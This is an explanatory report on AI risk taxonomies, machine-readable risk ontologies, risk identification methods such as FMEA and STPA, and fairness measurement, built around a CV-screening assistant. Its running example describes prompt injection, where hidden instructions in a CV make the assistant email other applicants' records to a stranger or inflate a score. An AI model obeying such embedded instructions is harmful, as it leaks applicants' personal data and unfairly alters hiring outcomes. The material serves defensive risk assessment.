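If two auditors put the same risk in different categories, nobody can compare their registers or add up the totals. There is little evidence on whether auditors using the MIT taxonomies would agree. A single reviewer classified each entry and discussed it with the team where that seemed useful. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), one person has both extracted and classified the new entries since the second version. The compilers measured agreement on which documents to include (21 of 23 in a trial round), but they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks as they did, and they recommend such a test.

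Rao and colleagues provide a partial substitute. They gave the language model GPT-4o the category definitions and had it sort the repository's entries into the seven domains. It chose the compilers' label for 83% of them. Two people assigning labels at random, in the proportions of the April 2025 version, would agree about 17% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a good score of roughly 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

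Many of the mismatches involved entries that fit more than one domain. One entry describes someone using a well-functioning system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The compilers had filed it under system safety, and the model labelled it malicious use. Another describes AI-generated content that spreads falsehoods, discrimination and privacy leaks. The compilers say that the domains are not mutually exclusive, yet they put each entry only in the most relevant one. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, allows several domain labels for each incident, which removes the forced choice but makes totals harder to interpret.

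The 83% is also little evidence of how well the model makes the distinctions that matter most for the assistant. Privacy and security share a domain, so a model could confuse the two every time without lowering its score. The labels were also compared with only one reviewer's judgement, so agreement does not prove that a label is right. Rao and colleagues later checked all the labels in a catalogue of their own by hand and found fewer than 1% wrong, but a person who can already see a defensible label is likely to accept it, which makes this an easier test than blind labelling.

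Studies in which several people label the same cases independently are small. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, reports a test in which three of its developers tagged the same five incidents. The test measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tags two coders share divided by the number that either of them used. If one coder tags the CV case "prompt injection" and "data leak", and another adds "email tool", they share two tags out of three and score 0.67. The three coders averaged 0.71. A language model scored only about 0.55 against the people, and the paper concludes that such models should support human coders, not replace them. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the model's score is more dated than the human one. But the human score comes from only five cases, and the coders had designed the categories, so they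 can be expected to agree more than strangers would.

Taxonomies in this field are normally tested on few incidents. The survey of taxonomies in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists three that their makers tested on 39, 41 and about 100 incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used a better design, in which two coders independently labelled a random 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children before discussing any of them. Nobody has yet tested the 24 MIT subdomains this way with coders from outside the MIT team.

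Software assigned the MIT labels in the AI Incident Database, and it put only 8 of 988 incidents in the "other" class for entity. The compilers used that class for 21% of the risks they coded. Incidents are more concrete than risks, which may explain part of the gap, but the software may also tend to assign a definite class where a person would be unsure.

Even the category numbers are unreliable. The AI Incident Database still uses an edition with 23 subdomains that lacks the one for multi-agent risks. On the repository's public website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks are 4.3, the reverse of the order in the 2026 paper. A register should therefore record each category's name and the taxonomy version as well as the number.

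### Machine-readable versions

Most taxonomies exist only as text or spreadsheets, so a person has to read them to apply them. An ontology is a formal list of kinds of things and the relations between them, written so that software can process it. Golpayegani and colleagues built two that follow the EU AI Act and ISO standards. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 kinds of things, such as "AI deployer" and "risk control", and 61 relations, such as "has risk". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms to these, including 118 purposes for using AI and 44 sources of risk.

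In AIRO's terms, the hidden instructions are a threat, and the assistant's tendency to follow them is a vulnerability. The unauthorised email is a consequence, the exposure of applicants' addresses is an impact, and the recruiter's check is a risk control. AIRO separates consequences from impacts so that one record can fit both ISO's definition of risk, which is about the organisation's objectives, and the AI Act, which is about harm to people.

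Once a company stores its records in this form, software can compare five facts about each system (the domain, purpose, capability, user and people affected) with the uses in Annex III of the AI Act and flag the systems that are probably high-risk. It can also generate technical documentation from the records, so that staff correct a fact once instead of in six documents, and prepare entries for the EU's database of high-risk systems. A company with one screening assistant gains little from this, but a bank with 300 AI systems could find out in seconds which of them read documents from outside and can also send email.

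A community group of the web standards body W3C maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which began with the terms of the GDPR. The group has since accepted concepts from AIRO and VAIR, so a company can describe its privacy assessment and its AI Act file in the same vocabulary. IBM used AIRO in Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of free tools that translate between taxonomies. If the provider labels risks by IBM's scheme and the employer by NIST's, the tools can suggest which labels correspond. They also use a language model to propose relevant risks from a description of how the AI is used.

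Such translations are approximate. For the risk of worse outcomes for protected groups, Eticas lists ten counterparts in eight other frameworks. It rates none as an exact match, nine as close and one as broader. Evidence from practice is limited too. Golpayegani and colleagues tried their ontologies on one invented system and two real ones. Of 63 works that cite AIRO, 22 reused it. Software can detect that a record has no entry for controls, but not that the recruiters named as the control stopped reading the emails in March.

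### Whether frequent mention means a large risk

The repository's compilers publish counts of how often authors mention each risk, but these counts don't measure how likely or severe a risk is.

An earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), updated in April 2025, gives two measures for each subdomain, and the same risks rank differently on each.

| Subdomain | Share of all risks | Share of documents that mention it |
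|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 6% | 63% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 17% |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 5% | 59% |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 37% |

Security ranks above privacy by number of entries but well below it by number of documents. This is probably because authors who write about attacks divide them into many types, and each type becomes an entry, while authors who mention privacy often give it a single line. Overlap between documents distorts the counts further. The repository contains the 2021, 2022 and 2023 taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues as three separate documents, although they are successive versions of related work.

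The compilers largely concede the point. They write that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, and that how attention should be distributed depends on evidence outside their review, which they call on others to supply. They do claim that the counts reveal gaps. For instance, only 7% of the frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting.

That is a fair defence, but they do not always keep to it. They suggest that regulators set training requirements for the 37% of risks that sources attribute to human decisions, and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI systems. These percentages describe how authors phrased their lists, so a regulator who used them to divide a budget would be basing it on wording. For the same reason, the fact that unequal performance accounts for 1% of the entries is no reason for an employer to rank it low.

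On average, a framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. A single published list is therefore likely to leave out most of the field.

### Which scheme for which job

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no single taxonomy serves every use, and the CV example supports this. For an employer with one system and little time, the 24 MIT subdomains are the best check for omissions. The employer can go through them in an hour or two and rule out most with a sentence of explanation. The 1,725 entries behind them better suit researchers, or someone who has found a relevant subdomain and wants to see how others have described it.

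A provider that builds or adapts a model will get more from IBM's Atlas, because it lists risks by origin, which helps identify the engineers who have to deal with each one. NIST's list of twelve risks is short enough to discuss in one meeting, and American customers are likely to know it, but it covers only generative AI. An employer that also uses an older statistical model to rank applicants needs another list for that model.

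Eticas's scheme is most useful when an organisation commissions an audit, because each subcategory corresponds to something an auditor can measure and a contract can specify. The buyer should choose the categories based on what the system can do rather than on a label such as "CV screening". AIRO and VAIR are worth the effort once a company has many systems or has to report on them to several authorities. The three layers from 2023 take little work to apply and are best used at the end, to check whether the tests cover only the model and leave out the people who use it.

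Specialised taxonomies of attacks, bias and privacy harms are more useful than the general scheme for designing tests. An organisation can use the general scheme to identify which specialised taxonomies it needs.

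## Turning a general taxonomy into a list of risks for one system

The category "compromise of privacy" applies equally to a hospital, a dating app and an assistant that screens job applicants, so it is too general to test for or assign to anyone. According to *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), an entry should describe who may be harmed, in what way, and under what conditions. For the screening assistant, an entry might describe a recruiter rejecting an applicant after reading the assistant's guess about their health, which can happen because the assistant writes free-form notes. Only someone who knows how the employer uses the assistant can write that entry.

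### Describing the system and the people it affects

The simplest way to describe the assistant is to follow one application through it.

1. An applicant uploads a CV, and a text extractor turns the file into plain text.
2. The assistant searches the applicant database for earlier applications from the same person.
3. The language model, which runs on the provider's servers, scores the application and writes notes.
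4. Recruiters read the shortlist and the notes.
5. The assistant drafts an email, a recruiter approves it, and the email service sends it.

At each step the employer should write down who can put text in, who can read the output, and how long anyone keeps it. Anyone with a web browser can put text in at step 1. At step 3 the CV leaves the employer's own computers, so the employer must ask whether the provider keeps it and trains later models on it. If so, those models may retain passages and reproduce them for another customer, which is known as memorisation. Recruiters would never discover this by using the assistant.

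No single person can answer all these questions. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. They divide a product built on a foundation model (a general model that many products run on) into six parts: the field of use (e.g. hiring), the specific problem (e.g. shortlisting applicants), the context (who uses the output and where it goes), the training data, the model, and the prompt (the instructions and other input the model receives).

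From this they derive four requirements for a method of identifying risks. It should consider every part of the system, and the way the system is used should determine which risks matter. It should match each risk to the part it comes from and to the stage of development at which someone can recognise it. People who know little about AI risk should be able to understand its questions. For the assistant, the provider's engineers would answer questions about the training data, and the head of recruitment would answer those about what recruiters do with the scores. If the employer later uses the same model for a staff helpdesk, it can reuse what it knows about the model and needs to examine only the new use and context.

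The list of people affected should go well beyond the users. For a hiring scenario, *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) lists the applicant, other and future applicants, the applicant's family and friends, demographic groups, the hiring manager, the company and the developers. The assistant also affects referees, whose names and telephone numbers enter the database although they did not apply.

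### Filtering the taxonomy by use

In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how Singapore's government technology agency adapts general risks to its own chatbots. They advise organisations to collect the risks relevant to their use of AI, work out how each would appear in practice and whether it is acceptable, and then check the list with legal, product, technical and compliance staff. For example, an aerospace manufacturer may care little about hateful output but a great deal about wrong technical details, while a companion chatbot can make occasional factual mistakes but must not abuse its users.

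Piorkowski and colleagues turn this judgement into questions. They asked a panel of five AI risk researchers when each of five risks would become relevant, and the panel named 14 conditions. For example, a model might generate falsehoods if its developers had found falsehoods in the training data and left them there. Piorkowski and colleagues turned the conditions into three questionnaires, for when someone defines the use, when the organisation acquires a model, and when it builds the product. Respondents can answer "Not found in the documentation", but Piorkowski and colleagues would still flag the risk, because nothing shows that it is absent. They leave the final decision to the organisation.

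The questionnaires can miss a risk. In the researchers' worked example, a chatbot for a visitor centre, three answers together flag prompt injection: people supply the input, they can see the output, and some of them may be malicious. A job applicant never sees the assistant's score, so someone filling in the questionnaire for the assistant could answer "no" to the question about seeing the output and drop the risk, although an attacker needs only the email with the stolen records. The researchers have not tried the questionnaires on users. The researchers also exclude risks that don't belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs and communities, and warn that these need another method.

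The employer also has to decide how finely to divide the remaining risks. Goh and colleagues recommend separate entries only where the remedies differ, so instructions in white text and in tiny print belong in one row, because the same control stops both. Hidden instructions to email out records and to award a top score need separate rows, because restricting the email account stops only the leak. Goh and colleagues also suggest taking definitions from the law where possible. For bias, that means comparing the groups that discrimination law protects, such as women, older applicants and disabled applicants.

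If the employer rules out risks from interactions between AI systems because the assistant works alone, it should record that reason and reconsider it before connecting the assistant to another agent.

### Two methods for finding what the taxonomy lacks

Filtering a list of risks can only shorten it. Safety engineers have two established methods for adding risks, and Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both on an AI system in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023).

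In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part and lists how each part could fail. For each failure, the analyst notes the effect, the cause and any control that would reveal it, then scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Here are three lines for the assistant, with invented scores.

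| Function | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract text from the CV | Drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV | The applicant seems to lack experience and gets a low score | 7 | 6 | 9 | 378 |
| Find earlier applications | Returns the record of someone with the same name | A recruiter reads a stranger's data and may judge the applicant by it | 6 | 3 | 7 | 126 |
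| Send emails | The email service stops working | Invitations arrive late | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The lost column ranks highest mainly because nobody would notice it. The recruiter sees a low score and has no reason to open the original file. If people who trained abroad use two-column layouts more often than others, the fault also biases scores against them.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines who controls what, and can find hazards even when no component fails. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the assistant, one loss is that qualified people miss a fair chance at a job, and one hazard is that the assistant favours one group without anyone noticing. The analyst then diagrams everyone and everything that gives commands, along with the feedback each receives. In this case, the provider updates the model, the employer sets the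 scoring criteria and compares the groups' shortlisting rates once a year, and recruiters approve emails.

For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it in the wrong situation, or to give it too early or too late. Suppose the provider installs a new version of the model a week after the employer's annual comparison. The new version may favour group A more than the old one did, and almost 10,000 people will apply before the employer compares the groups again.

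The last step is to explain how the unsafe command could happen. Here the provider does not tell the employer about updates, so the employer does not know that its comparison is out of date. The remedy is to require the provider to announce each update and the employer to repeat the comparison before the new version goes live.

An FMEA of the assistant's parts would miss this risk, because the update installs correctly and every part works as designed. The STPA diagram would miss the lost column, because it shows the assistant as a single box and leaves out the text extractor. An analyst could draw a more detailed diagram or also apply FMEA to the update process, but either would take more time.

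Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to a text-to-image system used by artists, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts. They used each method to analyse three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and using the product. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, for a total of 60 to 72 hours.

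For the data stage, FMEA produced 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences, and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both showed that a filter for non-English text could delete new English words used by particular social groups, a problem the researchers had not seen widely discussed. Only STPA showed that the ethics team might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use.

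This is early evidence that the methods can find social harms as well as mechanical faults. The comparison between them is not fair, because the same person led both analyses and could carry ideas from one to the other. The researchers also did not compare either method with ordinary brainstorming, which would have taken far less effort. For an earlier paper, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani and colleagues described both methods to 30 practitioners at six companies. The practitioners' reactions suggested that the methods could provide useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

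### Tools that suggest risks

Software can also suggest risks, and researchers have tested several such tools on people who build or choose AI products.

- **Farsight**, by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), takes the prompt a developer is writing, finds news articles about related incidents, and uses a language model to propose uses, people affected and harms.
- **AHA!**, by Buçinca and colleagues, combines each group of people affected with each kind of faulty behaviour, such as a wrong rejection. Crowd workers and a language model then describe the harm that could follow.
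- **RiskRAG**, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), retrieves risks from the model cards of similar models and from incident records, and adapts them to the model in question. A model card is a short document about a model's uses, limits and risks.
- **RiskLens**, by Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), ranks past incidents by how closely their circumstances match those of a new product, including the technology, the field and the users.

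| Tool and study | People or test set | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsight, Wang and colleagues | 42 Google staff who write prompts | A written guide to harms that includes a taxonomy | Working alone afterwards, people found 2.4 more harms than before, or 3.0 more with a simpler version; users of the guide found 0.1 fewer |
| AHA!, Buçinca and colleagues | 4,113 harms in five scenarios, from 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 | Crowd workers alone and GPT-3 alone | For hiring, 13.6 kinds of harm per group of people affected, against 11.1 and 10.9 |
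| RiskRAG, Rao and colleagues | 50 developers judging models for hiring chatbots; later 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals | The risk sections of existing model cards | 74% of the first group preferred RiskRAG, as did 58%, 63% and 70% of the later groups |
| RiskLens, Tang and colleagues | 246 pairs of suggested incidents for 50 products | A search for similar text | GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens suggestion in 86.2% of pairs |

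Farsight has the most convincing result, because people still found more harms once they no longer had the tool. Raters judged the extra harms to be, on average, no more likely or severe than the others. But the raters barely agreed with one another (chance-corrected agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the study cannot establish whether people found more important harms.

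Combining sources in AHA! has an advantage partly because the combined list contains everything on the two separate lists, so it cannot cover fewer kinds of harm than either. Asking GPT-3 for twice as many answers might also have increased the variety. AHA! has a more serious gap for privacy, because it starts from faulty behaviour. If the assistant correctly guesses that an applicant has been ill, it has made no error, so the matrix has no place for the harm.

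When RiskRAG drew on the ten most similar models, it retrieved 75% of the risks listed in the cards of 215 popular models, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. Model cards are incomplete, so some of the unmatched suggestions were still valid, and a manual check of ten popular models found that most suggestions were relevant. In the hiring task, developers rated RiskRAG 4.27 out of 5 for relevance to the use, against 4.04 for the ordinary cards, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated its range of risks clearly higher (4.46 against 3.40). RiskRAG may therefore help an employer more with finding a wide range of risks than with selecting those that apply to its own use.

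The RiskLens result depends heavily on GPT-4o, which both labelled the training examples and judged the outcome. One researcher agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 86% of a sample of 50 pairs. The advantage held for 150 products from a later period, at 85.3%. After a study with 21 users, the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the figure rose to 91.4%. They changed the judging criteria at the same time, so the rise does not prove that the suggestions improved. The users also rated their own risk plans higher after using RiskLens, but the study had no control group, and they may have felt better prepared just from spending an hour or two thinking about risks.

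Current models would probably write better suggestions than GPT-3 and GPT-4o did, but someone at the employer would still have to decide which suggestions apply.

### Common faults, and when to stop

Many lists are too general because their authors copied them. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 model cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of these, 96% had text identical to another card's. A provider that builds on such a model may pass the same sentences to the employer, who then learns that the model "may produce biased output" but not which applicants the bias would harm.

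A checklist can also limit what people look for. In the Farsight study, several participants who used the written guide described its taxonomy as a mental checklist, and as a group they found no more harms afterwards than before. Some of the nine professionals who reviewed AHA! wanted teams to think for themselves before seeing any suggestions, and one worried that teams would simply paste the output into their assessments. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend AHA! mainly as a second check. The employer can likewise hold its own discussion before opening the taxonomy. That discussion should begin with who will use the assistant and for what, because most Farsight participants initially started from the ways a system could fail.

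Long lists are also hard to review. AHA! generated about 820 harms per scenario, which would take nearly 14 hours to read at one a minute. One professional feared that sorting through them would become the real work. If nobody ranks the items, the leak of 10,000 records is listed among minor harms such as a late email or a recruiter's boredom. Teams can shorten the list by merging items that share a control, then score the remaining items to rank them.

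Risk assessments often leave out the people affected. All 50 developers who assessed the hiring chatbots for RiskRAG were men under 40, a narrow group to judge whether a hiring tool is fair. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues propose surveying the public about uses and harms, because a few people still control how AI develops. An employer can do this on a small scale by asking former applicants, staff representatives and a disability organisation. Applicants who trained abroad might well mention that their CVs look different from local ones, which would lead the employer to the lost column without a formal analysis.

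No method can prove that a list is complete, so the employer needs a rule for when to stop searching. It could stop once every step of the data flow, every group of people affected and every command in the STPA diagram has a row or a written reason for having none. It could then give the list to someone who has not worked on it, along with a few past incidents from hiring. If that person finds nothing that needs a new control, further searching is probably worth less than testing the risks already on the list. The employer would resume the search after an update, a new connection or an incident.

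### Six risks of the screening assistant

The employer's full list would be longer, but these six are specific enough to test.

| Kind | Risk and people harmed | Conditions | How the employer finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | **Career gaps:** equally qualified applicants from group B get lower scores and lose places on the shortlist | The model treats gaps as a lack of experience, and gaps are more common in group B; an update may make this worse | Filtering the taxonomy; STPA for the update |
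| Bias | **Misread CVs:** applicants who trained abroad get low scores because part of their work history is missing | They use two-column layouts more often, and the text extractor drops a column | FMEA |
| Security | **Emailed records:** a CV with hidden instructions makes the assistant send other applicants' records to a stranger | The assistant follows text in the CV and can read the database, and a recruiter approves the email | Filtering the taxonomy |
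| Security | **Inflated score:** an applicant hides an instruction to award a top score, and honest applicants lose places | The assistant follows text in the CV, and recruiters trust the score | Dividing prompt injection by remedy |
| Privacy | **Guessed illness:** the assistant infers an illness from a two-year gap, and the applicant loses the job or has private matters exposed | The model writes free-form notes, and recruiters read them | Asking how a privacy risk would appear in practice |
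| Privacy | **CVs in training data:** another customer's assistant reproduces details of applicants or their referees | The provider trains on the employer's CVs without removing personal details, and the model memorises passages | Following the data flow |

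## Finding bias

The employer's list already contains two bias risks: lower scores for people with career gaps, and CVs that the text extractor misreads. Taxonomies of bias help a team look for other risks, and measurements show how large a disparity is. But different measures can give conflicting results, so the employer has to decide which one to rely on.

### Where bias comes from

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds more records of women, and the model improves. The other builds a model that predicts from résumés who would make a good lab technician. It rates women lower, so he also adds more data on women, but nothing changes because the model learns from people's ratings of earlier candidates, and the added ratings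 contain the same bias.

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of bias, following a system from data collection to use.

| Source | How it could affect the screening assistant | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Most engineers in the training text are men, so the model links the job with men | Could accurate data still produce an unfair result? |
| Representation bias | The training data contains few CVs from people who trained abroad | Which applicants are rare in the data? |
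| Measurement bias | The provider tuned the scores to recruiters' old ratings | What does the score stand in for, and is it equally accurate for everyone? |
| Aggregation bias | The model reads every two-year gap the same way, though some are parental leave | Does the same fact mean different things in different groups? |
| Learning bias | Training rewards overall accuracy, which errors in a small group barely reduce | What did training reward, and who lost by it? |
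| Evaluation bias | The provider tested only single-column CVs in English | Do the test cases resemble the real applicants? |
| Deployment bias | Recruiters treat a score meant as advice as the decision | What do people do with the output? |

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), NIST's guidance on bias, uses three broader categories. Statistical and computational bias covers much of the table above. Systemic bias comes from an institution's ordinary procedures and can occur without anyone being prejudiced. To find it, a team asks which of the employer's rules put a group at a disadvantage, such as a demand for five years of unbroken experience. Human bias covers errors in people's thinking, such as trusting a machine too readily. To find it, the team asks who takes each decision and what might sway them.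 Schwartz and colleagues argue that organisations concentrate on statistical and computational bias and neglect the other two, as an employer would if it audited only the model and never questioned the rule about unbroken experience.

While these schemes cover causes, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) identifies five types of harm, based on a review of 172 articles and frameworks. Allocative harm is the loss of opportunities or money, so the team asks who is missing from the shortlist. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or ignores a group. Someone has to read the assistant's notes to find it, because shortlisting rates would not reveal that the notes praise men for leadership and women for kindness. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people, so the team asks whose CVs the assistant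 misreads. Interpersonal harm affects relations between people, for instance if a manager treats a new colleague differently after reading the notes. Social-system harm affects society more broadly, so the team asks what happens if hundreds of employers use the same assistant.

A bias check can itself cause harm. Shelby and colleagues count it as representational harm when a system classifies people without letting them identify themselves. An employer does this if it checks for bias by guessing applicants' sex from their first names. Asking applicants avoids the problem, but some will decline to answer.

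### Measuring the gap

Suppose the provider updates the model. Over the next year the assistant again shortlists 1,200 of the 6,000 applicants in group A (20%), but only 560 of the 4,000 in group B (14%). The selection-rate ratio is 14/20, or 0.70. Under US guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues quote, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. At group A's rate, the assistant would have shortlisted 240 more people from group B.

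Now suppose reviewers read every application without seeing the score or the applicant's group, and judge 1,500 people in group A and 800 in group B to be qualified. The assistant shortlisted 900 of the 1,500 (60%) and 440 of the 800 (55%). On this measure the gap looks far smaller, because matching group A's rate would have added only 40 people from group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Name of the standard that requires equality |
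|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants who are shortlisted | 1,200 of 6,000 (20%) | 560 of 4,000 (14%) | Statistical parity |
| True positive rate: share of qualified applicants who are shortlisted | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | Equality of opportunity |
| False positive rate: share of unqualified applicants who are shortlisted | 300 of 4,500 (6.7%) | 120 of 3,200 (3.8%) | Error rate balance, together with the true positive rate |
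| Precision: share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | 440 of 560 (79%) | Predictive parity |

The last row shows that shortlisted people from group B are slightly more likely to be qualified. This could mean that the assistant applies a stricter standard to group B when shortlisting, yet a provider could quote the same figure as proof that its product is not biased against the group.

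### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In group A, 25% of applicants are qualified, and in group B 20%. These shares are the groups' base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links them to the other measures in one equation:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

For group A this gives 0.25 ÷ 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 × 0.60, or 6.7%, as in the table. The two groups have different base rates, so if they have the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ. The employer can therefore make some of the measures equal, but not all. The next table shows what each choice would mean for group B.

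| What the employer makes equal | Shortlisted from group B | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Group A, for comparison) | – | 20% | 60% | 6.7% | 75% |
| True positive rate and precision | 640 | 16% | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| True and false positive rates | 693 | 17% | 60% | 6.7% | 69% |
| Selection rate and true positive rate | 800 | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% |

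Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose the assistant gives each applicant a probability of being qualified. The first condition is calibration, meaning that in each group, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 are qualified, and likewise for other scores. The second is that qualified applicants have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified applicants do too.

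If the scores are calibrated, they must average 0.25 in group A and 0.20 in group B. Let *q* be the average score of qualified applicants and *u* that of unqualified ones. Then 0.25*q* + 0.75*u* = 0.25 for group A, and 0.20*q* + 0.80*u* = 0.20 for group B. The only solution is *q* = 1 and *u* = 0, which means that the assistant predicts perfectly who is qualified. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores given by human recruiters.

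Even an assistant that predicted perfectly, shortlisting exactly the qualified applicants, would select 25% of group A and 20% of group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.80.

### Which measure should count

The best-known dispute about these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova's analysis supports both statements. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

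The main argument for using selection rates in hiring is that they require no judgement about who is qualified. Chouldechova considers them well suited to employment, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required. The other measures depend on that judgement, which can be biased. Suppose the reviewers, like the assistant, took career gaps for a lack of experience and wrongly marked 200 people in group B as unqualified, and the assistant rejected all 200. Group B then has 1,000 qualified applicants, the same 25% as group A. The assistant shortlisted 440 of them, or 44%, rather than the 55% calculated from the reviewers' labels.

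Critics object that selection rates don't account for whether people can do the job. The employer could reach a ratio of 1 by also selecting 240 of group B's rejected applicants at random, but only about 25 of them would be qualified. An assistant that made no mistakes would fail the four-fifths rule if 19% of group B were qualified instead of 20%. These critics consider selection fair when equally qualified people have an equal chance, whichever group they belong to.

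Precision and calibration matter most to the people who use the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.3 means different things in the two groups, the person who reads it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. But a tool can have high precision for group B because it shortlists only the most obvious candidates from that group.

For this employer, the selection-rate ratio works best as a first warning sign, because it is easy to calculate and biased reviewers cannot distort it. The true positive rate then helps to explain any gap in selection rates, provided the reviewers' criteria come from the job itself. The employer should set limits for both measures before seeing the results, because it could otherwise pick whichever of the four measures the assistant passes.

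The assistant can reject a person because of a disability even when average results are equal across groups. Schwartz and colleagues note that US disability law treats this as "screen out". A blind applicant whose screen-reader software produces an unusual file, for example, needs a way to ask for a different assessment.

### Small groups and samples

Suppose 50 applicants belong to a small ethnic group and the assistant shortlists six of them, or 12%. The ratio of that rate to group A's 20% is 0.60, which looks worse than group B's ratio. But the 95% confidence interval for the small group's rate runs from about 6% to 24%, so the true ratio could be from 0.3 to 1.2. Shortlisting two more applicants from the small group would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

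The figures for group B are more certain. The six-percentage-point gap in selection rates has an interval of about 4.5 to 7.5 points. The five-point gap among qualified applicants has a wider interval, about 1 to 9 points, because it is based on fewer people.

That second interval also assumes that reviewers read all 10,000 applications, which would take over 800 hours at five minutes each. Reading a sample of 400 from group B would take 33 hours. About 80 of those applicants would be qualified, and about 44 of the 80 would be shortlisted, which would give an interval from 44% to 65%. This sample would be too small to distinguish group B's 55% from group A's 60%.

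An employer can combine data from several years or several similar jobs to get a larger sample. But if the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the sample mixes results from two different systems. In a very large sample, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. According to Schwartz and colleagues, US courts disagree on whether a gap must also be large enough to matter in practice.

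### Tests of language models in hiring

Researchers often test for bias with pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which avoids having to decide who is qualified. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite such applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the applicant with a typically White name 953 times and only the one with a typically Black name 443 times, a net advantage of 2.12 percentage points for White names. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies found a 1.6-point gap in the same direction.

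Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one model represents the older generation.

Other tests of names have found even less. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. An applicant's place in the list had at least as large an effect as any group, with the first person gaining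 about a tenth of a rank. To test their method, the researchers also planted artificial biases. The method recovered large ones well but could not reliably tell the smallest from zero, so the models may still have small biases.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found little or no name bias in four models. The study used 210 résumés for 14 jobs and included Indian surnames associated with protected castes. When the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés affected the choice.

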